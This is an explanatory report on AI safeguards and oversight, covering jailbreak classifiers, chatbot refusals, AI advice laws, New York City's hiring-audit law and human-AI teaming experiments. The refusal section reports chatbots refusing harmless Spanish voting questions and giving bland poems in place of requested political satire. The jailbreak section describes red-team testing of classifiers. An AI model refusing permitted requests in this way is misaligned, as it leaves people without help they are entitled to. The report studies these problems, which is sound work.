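Anthropic built its classifiers to block universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. The first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was similarly robust in tests with artificial prompts and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

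*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the successor system, which refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. This is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks, but an attack that obtained full answers to only three questions would not have counted as a success.

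The low refusal rate comes partly from screening in two stages. A classifier that uses little computing checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage therefore takes some extra computing but doesn't annoy the user. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second refuses 1% of those. Out of a million harmless exchanges, the second classifier checks 50,000 and refuses 500, or 0.05% of the total. But a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

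A refusal rate on real traffic also includes both correct and mistaken refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, ten million exchanges produce 5,000 refusals. If 500 of them blocked real attempts to get help with weapons, the other 4,500, or 90%, were mistakes, even though the chatbot refused fewer than one in 2,000 harmless requests. Biology students and chemists would probably get far more than their share of the mistaken refusals.

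Results are weaker where the harm depends on who is asking and why. In Anthropic's simulations of influence operations, where someone uses fake personas or deceptive posts to manipulate opinion, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and the larger Opus 4.7 94%. A real voter's post about a candidate can match a fake persona's post word for word, so the text alone often doesn't show which one the user wants. Anthropic also uses monitoring and a team that investigates coordinated abuse, both of which can draw on evidence from many conversations.

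### Harmless requests refused

The Innovating for the Public Good test included Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Although voting questions are harmless in any language, 32% of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner gives one figure for all three outcomes, so the share of actual refusals could be much smaller, though the result for the voter is the same.

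The answers that voters did get were also likely to be worse in Spanish. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model scored lower in Spanish, but the gap was only 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 each for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini.

Political criticism is a harder case, because developers may have commercial or legal reasons to avoid it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined how language models handle requests for such criticism. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that applications built on many major models could be spreading restrictions that reflect particular governments' efforts to suppress criticism. The board also found that refusals take many forms, which can confuse users. This variety also makes refusals hard to count. If a user requests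 a satirical poem about a president and the model writes a bland poem about leadership, a tally of explicit refusals will not include it.

Chatbots sometimes answer questions when a refusal would be better. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, asked chatbots about UK public services and compared the responses with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but that the chatbots tried to answer every query and rarely admitted to not knowing something.

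### Disclaimers

Developers could leave an answer in place and add a warning, but such warnings have largely disappeared from models' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 models to 0.97% in 2025 models. For models that interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

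These figures cover the models' own text. Many chatbots also display a permanent line on the screen saying that the system can make mistakes.

It's unclear how much users lost. A warning on every answer doesn't help them tell a wrong dose from a right one. It may remind someone to call a pharmacist, but people also learn to skip text they have seen many times. A warning that appeared mainly on unreliable answers would be far more useful, but the developer would first need to know which answers are unreliable.

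### Bans on professional advice

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The law combines an output restriction with human approval. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

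California took a narrower approach in October 2025 with AB 489, which prohibits AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. A chatbot may still explain what a blood test result means, as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor. This rule is easier to enforce from the chatbot's text, because a phrase such as "as your physician" is easier to spot than bad advice.

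New York bill S7263, introduced in 2025, went further than either law. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm from substantive advice in fields including medicine and law, if giving that advice would count as unlicensed practice for a person. Telling users they are talking to a chatbot would not be a defence.

The woman ranked 212th by the warehouse company's tool might suspect discrimination and ask a chatbot how long she has to file a complaint. The usual federal limit is 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. If the chatbot told her she had two years, she could miss the deadline and lose her case. A ban on legal advice would prevent that error, but it would also keep the chatbot from giving her the correct deadline, and she may not have the money for a lawyer.

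The same trade-off applies to therapy, with higher stakes. A ban can keep someone in crisis from relying on a system that responds badly, and it stops companies from selling software as a substitute for treatment. But it also removes a source of support at night for people on a waiting list. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A user who asks how to calm down before a job interview could be asking for self-help or therapy, and a company facing fines has a reason to refuse more than the law requires.

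### What tests from outside cannot show

De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through developer interfaces, which companies use to build a model into their own software. They caution that these interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Claude's developer interface, for example, lacks both the TurboVote banner and the standing instructions on political neutrality that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai.

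Developers have raised this objection before. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News, 2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that testing through such interfaces made the analysis "meaningless". Proof News replied that many apps run on the same interfaces, so voters may be using these versions without knowing it. Meta's objection is right for people who use its own chatbot, but not for those who use these other apps. The objection is also weaker for some safeguards, such as a banner, which would have shown voters where to check a date but left the wrong date in the answer.

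Consumer products don't necessarily do better. Muse Spark, the only model that de la Fuente and colleagues tested in its consumer app, had the lowest accuracy of the six. They warn that its results aren't directly comparable because the procedure was different. To isolate the effect of the interface, a tester would have to put the same questions to the same model inside and outside the app on the same day.

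Chance also affects the scores, because models can answer the same question differently each time and de la Fuente and colleagues asked each one only once. With 150 English voter questions per model, a score of 64% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, even if one treats the questions as a random sample. Claude Sonnet's 3-point lead over Muse Spark could therefore be due to chance, but its 25-point gap to GPT-5.5 is too large for that. The researchers also used sessions with no history, whereas real users have long conversations and stored profiles.

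Results also go out of date quickly. In September, Nix (*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, 2026) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were answering more questions about the midterms, and ChatGPT's source of voting data changed again in October. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025) built AI Watchman to track refusals over time, because companies often change their moderation policies and disclose little about them. Metaxa and Engler (*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, 2026) argue for such continuous monitoring so that the public can see how AI affects politics.

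Repeated tests can show that a chatbot's behaviour has changed, but usually not why. A new refusal might come from retraining, a stricter classifier or an edited instruction, and only the developer's records can show which.

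## The record of New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Its council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Researchers have since searched for the audits, interviewed auditors and re-analysed the published numbers.

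### What an employer has to do

If the warehouse company is hiring in the Bronx, it must first decide whether the law covers its tool. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to issue a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rule, the output meets this last condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

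The law therefore doesn't cover a company that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and work experience 60%. If the company splits experience into two criteria worth 30% each, the law applies, even though the score's weight hasn't changed. The warehouse company could also argue that its recruiter reads the whole file and treats the score as one minor factor among several. If that is true, human approval exempts the tool from the audit requirement.

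If the law applies, the employer needs an audit no more than a year old. The vendor may arrange it, but the employer is responsible. The auditor must not have been involved in developing or using the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. Auditors need no licence or approval from the city.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, using selection rates, or scoring rates if the tool only scores people. The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The summary must also state how many of the people assessed are of unknown sex or race. Auditors may not infer either from names or other clues.

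The data for a bias audit should normally come from real applicants. An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for either statistical significance or test data.

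Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit results on the employment section of its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and say which qualifications the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

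The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost about $547,000. Failing to notify candidates is also a violation.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1.0 if both publish their figures. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

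### How the same applicants can give different ratios

The warehouse company's tool selected 132 of 600 men and 68 of 400 women. Add race, with four categories in place of the law's seven to keep the table short:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 72 | 24.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 150 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.83 |
| Hispanic men | 125 | 25 | 20.0% | 0.83 |
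| Native American men | 25 | 5 | 20.0% | 0.83 |
| White women | 200 | 38 | 19.0% | 0.79 |
| Black women | 100 | 14 | 14.0% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic women | 85 | 13 | 15.3% | 0.64 |
| Native American women | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.83 |

The lowest ratio by race alone is exactly 0.80, from selection rates of 17.6% for Black applicants and 22% for white applicants. The ratio by sex alone is 0.77. Only the combined table shows that Black women are selected at little more than half the rate of white men.

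The last row depends on very few people. If the tool had picked two of the 15 Native American women instead of three, their ratio would have been 0.56. If it had picked five, their rate of 33% would have been the highest, and every other group's ratio would have fallen. The ratio would have been 0.72 for white men and 0.42 for Black women, even though the tool selected both groups at the same rates as before. Because Native American women are 1.5% of the pool, the auditor could then leave them out, which would return Black women's ratio to 0.58.

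The 2% exception gives less protection in small pools. In one of DCWP's worked examples, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants and tie for the highest scoring rate.

Small groups also produce low ratios by chance. If a fair tool selects 20% of applicants on average, the selection rate for a group of 20 people will fall below four-fifths of that average about 41% of the time. For a group of 200, this happens about 6% of the time.

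Now suppose that 50 more people applied and left the demographic questions blank. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far such gaps could move a result. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ people have unknown demographics, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes they were all selected. For Black women, the limits are 9.3% and 42.7%. If white men's rate is held at 24%, the impact ratio for Black women could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.78.

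The company can narrow this range because it knows which of the 50 applicants the tool selected, even though it doesn't know their demographics. If the tool selected ten of them, the worst case is that all 40 rejected applicants were Black women, and the best case is that all ten selected applicants were. The range shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.91. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people with unknown demographics, which the law doesn't require.

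Pooling employers' data can hide a gap completely. Suppose the vendor combines the warehouse company's data with a retailer's, where the tool selected 30% of both groups (900 of 3,000 white men and 300 of 1,000 Black women). The pooled ratio for Black women is 0.97, and the warehouse company may publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.58.

Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose a clinic selects half of its 400 female and 100 male applicants, and a courier firm selects a tenth of its 100 female and 400 male applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled rates are 42% for women and 18% for men, a ratio of 0.43.

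### Missing audits

Very few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both.

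The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates and from leading internship providers. The researchers added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study. The 5% publication rate is therefore probably higher than it would have been in a sample of ordinary New York employers.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the definition, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was due. Of the 26 employers that replied to the team's inquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for New York City jobs.

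For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July and December 2023. Several said the definition of a covered tool left too much to interpretation. Participants who knew how the city drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, while industry groups had asked it to keep it.

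Employers also have a reason to hide an audit they have paid for. A published ratio of 0.58 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors told Wright and colleagues that clients had commissioned audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they couldn't find out why.

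The published audits thus probably overrepresent favourable results. They can't show how common disparities are among hiring tools in the city, or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies.

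The 17 potential violations may include more than one by the same company. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither count covers employers that had published nothing, which may include the worst offenders.

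The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two about these tools during the review period. The low number is only weak evidence that employers were complying. When the state's auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and employers who ignore the law are the least likely to tell them about it.

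DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints better, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt, who report this response, work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the published audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

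WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has since become more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to review their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes could matter a great deal for Local Law 144, but many of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern consumer issues such as pricing and subscriptions.

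A city council bill that Hoodline described in May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change the audit requirements for employers.

### Audits on poor data

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but many existing audits use data that can't support a conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no central repository, so they spent hundreds of hours searching, and they found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

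About 16% of the reports used test data. In some, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are near 1.0 whatever the real tool does. Other test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but readers often couldn't tell which employers those people had applied to. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may permit this where employers pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant can't learn from such a report how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants.

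In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their limits to every ratio for which they had the necessary counts, and found that the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of them. That calculation assumes everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, which is very unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

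In interviews, auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted handing over data, and that some auditors still inferred sex and race from names despite the ban. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", since the city's guidance includes almost no instructions for sampling the data.

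An impact ratio under the law can't exceed 1.0, because the denominator is the highest rate. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.0, mainly because of disagreement over which groups could serve as the reference. If the Native American women in the warehouse example have a rate of 33%, and an auditor excludes them when choosing the reference group but still reports their ratio to white men, that ratio is 1.39.

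Companies still advertised their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants for any group in the public version of that audit.

### Disparities in the published audits

Despite the gaps, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, never by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the group with the low rate was non-white and the comparison group was white. The rest showed no clear pattern.

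In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. That figure is a share of individual ratios, while the 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. A full table under the law has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The 53% is therefore compatible with most individual ratios being high.

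It also doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, since chance or real differences in qualifications can produce low ratios too. But employers can withhold bad results, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

### Audits that leave out job performance

Even with complete data and correct calculations, a good impact ratio doesn't show that a tool works, since choosing candidates by lottery would produce one just as good. It also doesn't show whether the recruiter corrects the tool's proposals. The law does not require auditors to test whether a tool predicts job performance. Gerchick and colleagues describe no published audit that did so, and report that nearly all covered only the sex and race categories the law requires. Groves and colleagues found that some audits went well beyond the required ratios, but the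 additions they describe concern companies' accountability processes and readiness for an audit. Vendors may have unpublished validation studies.

Outside researchers have tested a few tools in other ways. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (2022), Rhea and colleagues examined two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that infer a candidate's personality from a CV or online profile. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. A person's character doesn't change with the file format, so at least one score must be wrong. The researchers concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument.

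In a less formal test for MIT Technology Review in 2021, the journalist Hilke Schellmann answered an automated English-language interview by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia article. The tool, made by Curious Thing, scored her English competence 6 out of 9.

These tests are several years old and cover only a few products, so they are weak evidence about the average tool in use today. They also catch only gross failures. A tool could give a CV the same score every time it is submitted, yet its scores could be unrelated to job performance. Checking for that relationship requires performance records, which exist only for the people hired. If the warehouse company hires only from the top 200, all of its new supervisors have similar scores, so even a good tool may seem to predict little about their performance.

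### The case for keeping and widening the law

The strongest argument for keeping Local Law 144 is that it made these numbers public. Without it, researchers could not have compared 116 audits or discovered that some of them used random scores. A published ratio can also give a regulator or a rejected applicant a starting point for further inquiry. Some of the auditors said the process had led clients to document their systems and give more staff a say in how the company uses AI. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

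Groves and colleagues are more critical, concluding that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because its duties fall on employers while vendors control the tools and much of the data. They recommend that future laws hold developers accountable as well. While the city was writing the rules, vendors and hiring platforms argued that the law was already too broad and burdensome.

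Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Several would cost little, such as a public repository, a standard file format and a ban on overwriting old audits. They also want employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a covered tool. That would make missing audits easier to spot, but employers could still decide that their tools weren't covered. If employers also had to register that decision and their reasons, DCWP could check them.

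Other proposals would have auditors examine more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age, and report disparities across the full range of scores, including at the cut-offs employers use. Missing data would probably be an even bigger problem for disability than it is for race, since many applicants will not want to disclose a condition to an employer.

A pass mark of 0.8 would be simple to add, but some accurate tools would fail it and some useless ones would pass. The federal guidelines are a better model because they require an employer with a low ratio to show that its tool is valid. Under the present law, the warehouse company only has to post its selection rates on its website, 24% for white men and 14% for Black women. Under the federal approach, it would have to show that the tool identifies good supervisors before it could go on selecting people at those rates.

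## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

A bias audit under Local Law 144 covers the hiring tool but not the recruiter who reviews its proposals. To find out whether the recruiter's approval makes the decisions more accurate, researchers have to compare people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI on the same task. They have run more than a hundred such experiments, and several teams have pooled the results.

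### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

The definitions of augmentation and synergy come from the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three measurements. Those papers describe 106 experiments and provide 370 effect sizes.

Some of the experiments measured the share of correct answers, others the size of errors or the quality of a text. The reviewers put them all on one scale, Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

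$$g = \frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If participants' accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points and a *g* of −0.2 is a loss of 2 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On a scale where one standard deviation is 10 points, those are a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3 points.

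The gain over people alone may be overstated, because small experiments tended to report larger gains, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. The reviewers found no such pattern for the loss.

About 85% of the effect sizes come from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options. The average effect size was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) for these tasks and +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The creation result is based on only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no synergy, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

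Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, such as filling in the details of an image after choosing its subject. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

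When the recruiter approves a proposal, she is doing a decision task. Rewriting the tool's draft assessments would be closer to a creation task, and the more favourable average for such tasks might apply.

These averages are poor predictors of how any particular tool will perform. The reviewers estimate that about 98% of the variation among the effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

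### Who is better alone

Much of that variation depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination did better than either on average (*g* = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone on average (*g* = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37).

One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast well, because the researchers kept the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of participants the same and changed the task:

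| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the bird images. Participants came close to that limit on the bird images, but on the reviews they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

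Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that people mostly stick to their own judgement, and this hurts their performance less when their judgement is better than the AI's.

Mandatory approval may reduce accuracy when a company buys a tool because it outperforms the staff, since adding a person lowered accuracy on average in experiments where the AI outperformed people. Approval is more likely to help if the tool is cheaper than the staff but no more accurate.

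In August 2026 the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla applied this reasoning to medicine in the journal JAMA. According to Medical Economics, they cited the 2024 review, which includes at least 20 medical experiments, and argued that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, bringing a physician back into the process tends to worsen outcomes. The physician Sumant Ranji called this a bold prediction in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) and saw medicine's long experience with quality improvement as a reason for caution.

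The review supports the argument as an average over very different tasks, but it gives much less support for removing physicians from any particular task. The review also notes that people may be worth including where they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls.

### Generative AI

The search for the 2024 review ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the systems it covers were older prediction models. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, *AutoAnalysis*, includes only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review, but its averages are similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second average comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out 8 outliers changes it to −0.20.

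Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the suggestion in the 2024 review, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made from the full text, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. Some entries are probably still wrong, but the errors would have to be biased in one direction to produce the loss.

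A more serious limitation is that the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of its experiments probably tested models well behind those in use in late 2026. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, the pattern in the older experiments suggests that people working with AI will more often do worse than the AI alone.

Conversation may be an exception. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% alone and raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. The weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39% alone but raised people's accuracy by 16 points. With both models, the person and model together did better than either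 alone.

Copying the model's answers can't explain all of the improvement, because people also improved on questions the model could not solve alone. Someone who knows a little physics can notice that the model has misread a question and ask again.

Riedl and Weidmann got very different results when they applied the same analysis to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with an explanation and could not reply to it. The advice helped when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so the contrast doesn't prove that dialogue made the difference. But an ordinary approval screen is much more like the fixed advice than the conversation, because the recruiter sees a score and an assessment and chooses whether to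 accept them.

### Explanations and feedback

Designers often add explanations to help reviewers catch errors. For example, the hiring tool might highlight the lines of an application that lowered its score. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). Most of that gain came from the predictions, since adding explanations to them improved performance by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

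Even this small benefit is uncertain. It falls to 0.07, with an interval (−0.01 to 0.15) that includes zero, when studies at high risk of bias, such as those with unclear random assignment, are excluded. Haag also found no clear difference between kinds of explanation, such as highlighting influential words, showing similar cases, or describing what change would have reversed the prediction.

Explanations may help only when people can learn which ones to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, August 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review to see whether participants were told the right answer after each case or batch of cases. Only 10 papers included such feedback, and they supply 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

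The table gives their estimates of synergy. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

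(The differences don't match simple subtraction because each is the midpoint of its own estimated distribution.)

Explanations were associated with a loss when participants received no feedback and a gain when they did. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. But the estimated gain is uncertain because its interval extends well below zero. The estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, apparently from just four papers.

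Berger and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. None of the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the tasks in the feedback studies may have suited people better. Only three of the ten feedback papers tracked how participants' use of the AI changed from case to case.

Participants in the Bansal experiment, one of the four papers, had both explanations and immediate feedback. They still did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

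Real reviewers rarely get such feedback. The recruiter may wait months to learn whether a new supervisor is any good, and because of the selective labels problem, she gets no feedback on most of her rejections. If explanations need feedback to be useful, adding them to her screen may do little unless the company also finds a way to tell her about her mistakes.

### Rebuilding accuracy from 41,809 judgments

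*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, lets readers trace how people with advice end up doing worse than the AI, which the pooled averages don't show. The researchers combined 10 datasets with a total of 41,809 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people. Participants looked for skin cancer, classified growths in the bowel, spotted deepfakes and false headlines, judged online reviews and predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

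On average the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was right while the person's own judgement disagreed in 21% of all cases, and wrong while the person disagreed in 13%. Subtraction gives the other two groups, 56% in which both were right and 10% in which both were wrong:

| | Share of all cases | Final decision right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person agrees | 56% | 100% |
| AI right, person disagrees | 21% | 34% |
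| AI wrong, person disagrees | 13% | 80% |
| AI wrong, person agrees | 10% | 0% |

The last column assumes that people who already agree with the AI don't change their minds. The 34% is how often people gave up their own wrong answer for the AI's right one, and the 80% is how often they kept their own right answer against the AI's wrong one. Accuracy is then roughly

$$\text{person alone: } 56 + 13 = 69\%$$

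$$\text{person with advice: } 56 + 0.34 \times 21 + 0.80 \times 13 \approx 73.5\%$$

$$\text{AI alone: } 77\%$$

AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, but following the AI every time would have raised it by 8. People rejected about 45% of the AI's wrong outputs and 18% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio needed to exceed 3.3 for their overrides to improve on following the AI every time.

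These figures are approximate. They combine averages from datasets in which the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%, and in some of those datasets people with advice did better than the AI.

In about 14 of every 100 cases, these participants kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one. In fewer than 3, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is the strict definition of over-reliance. The broad definition also counts the 10 cases in which both were wrong from the start, bringing the total to nearly 13. Training that only warns reviewers against trusting AI too much could therefore make such results worse.

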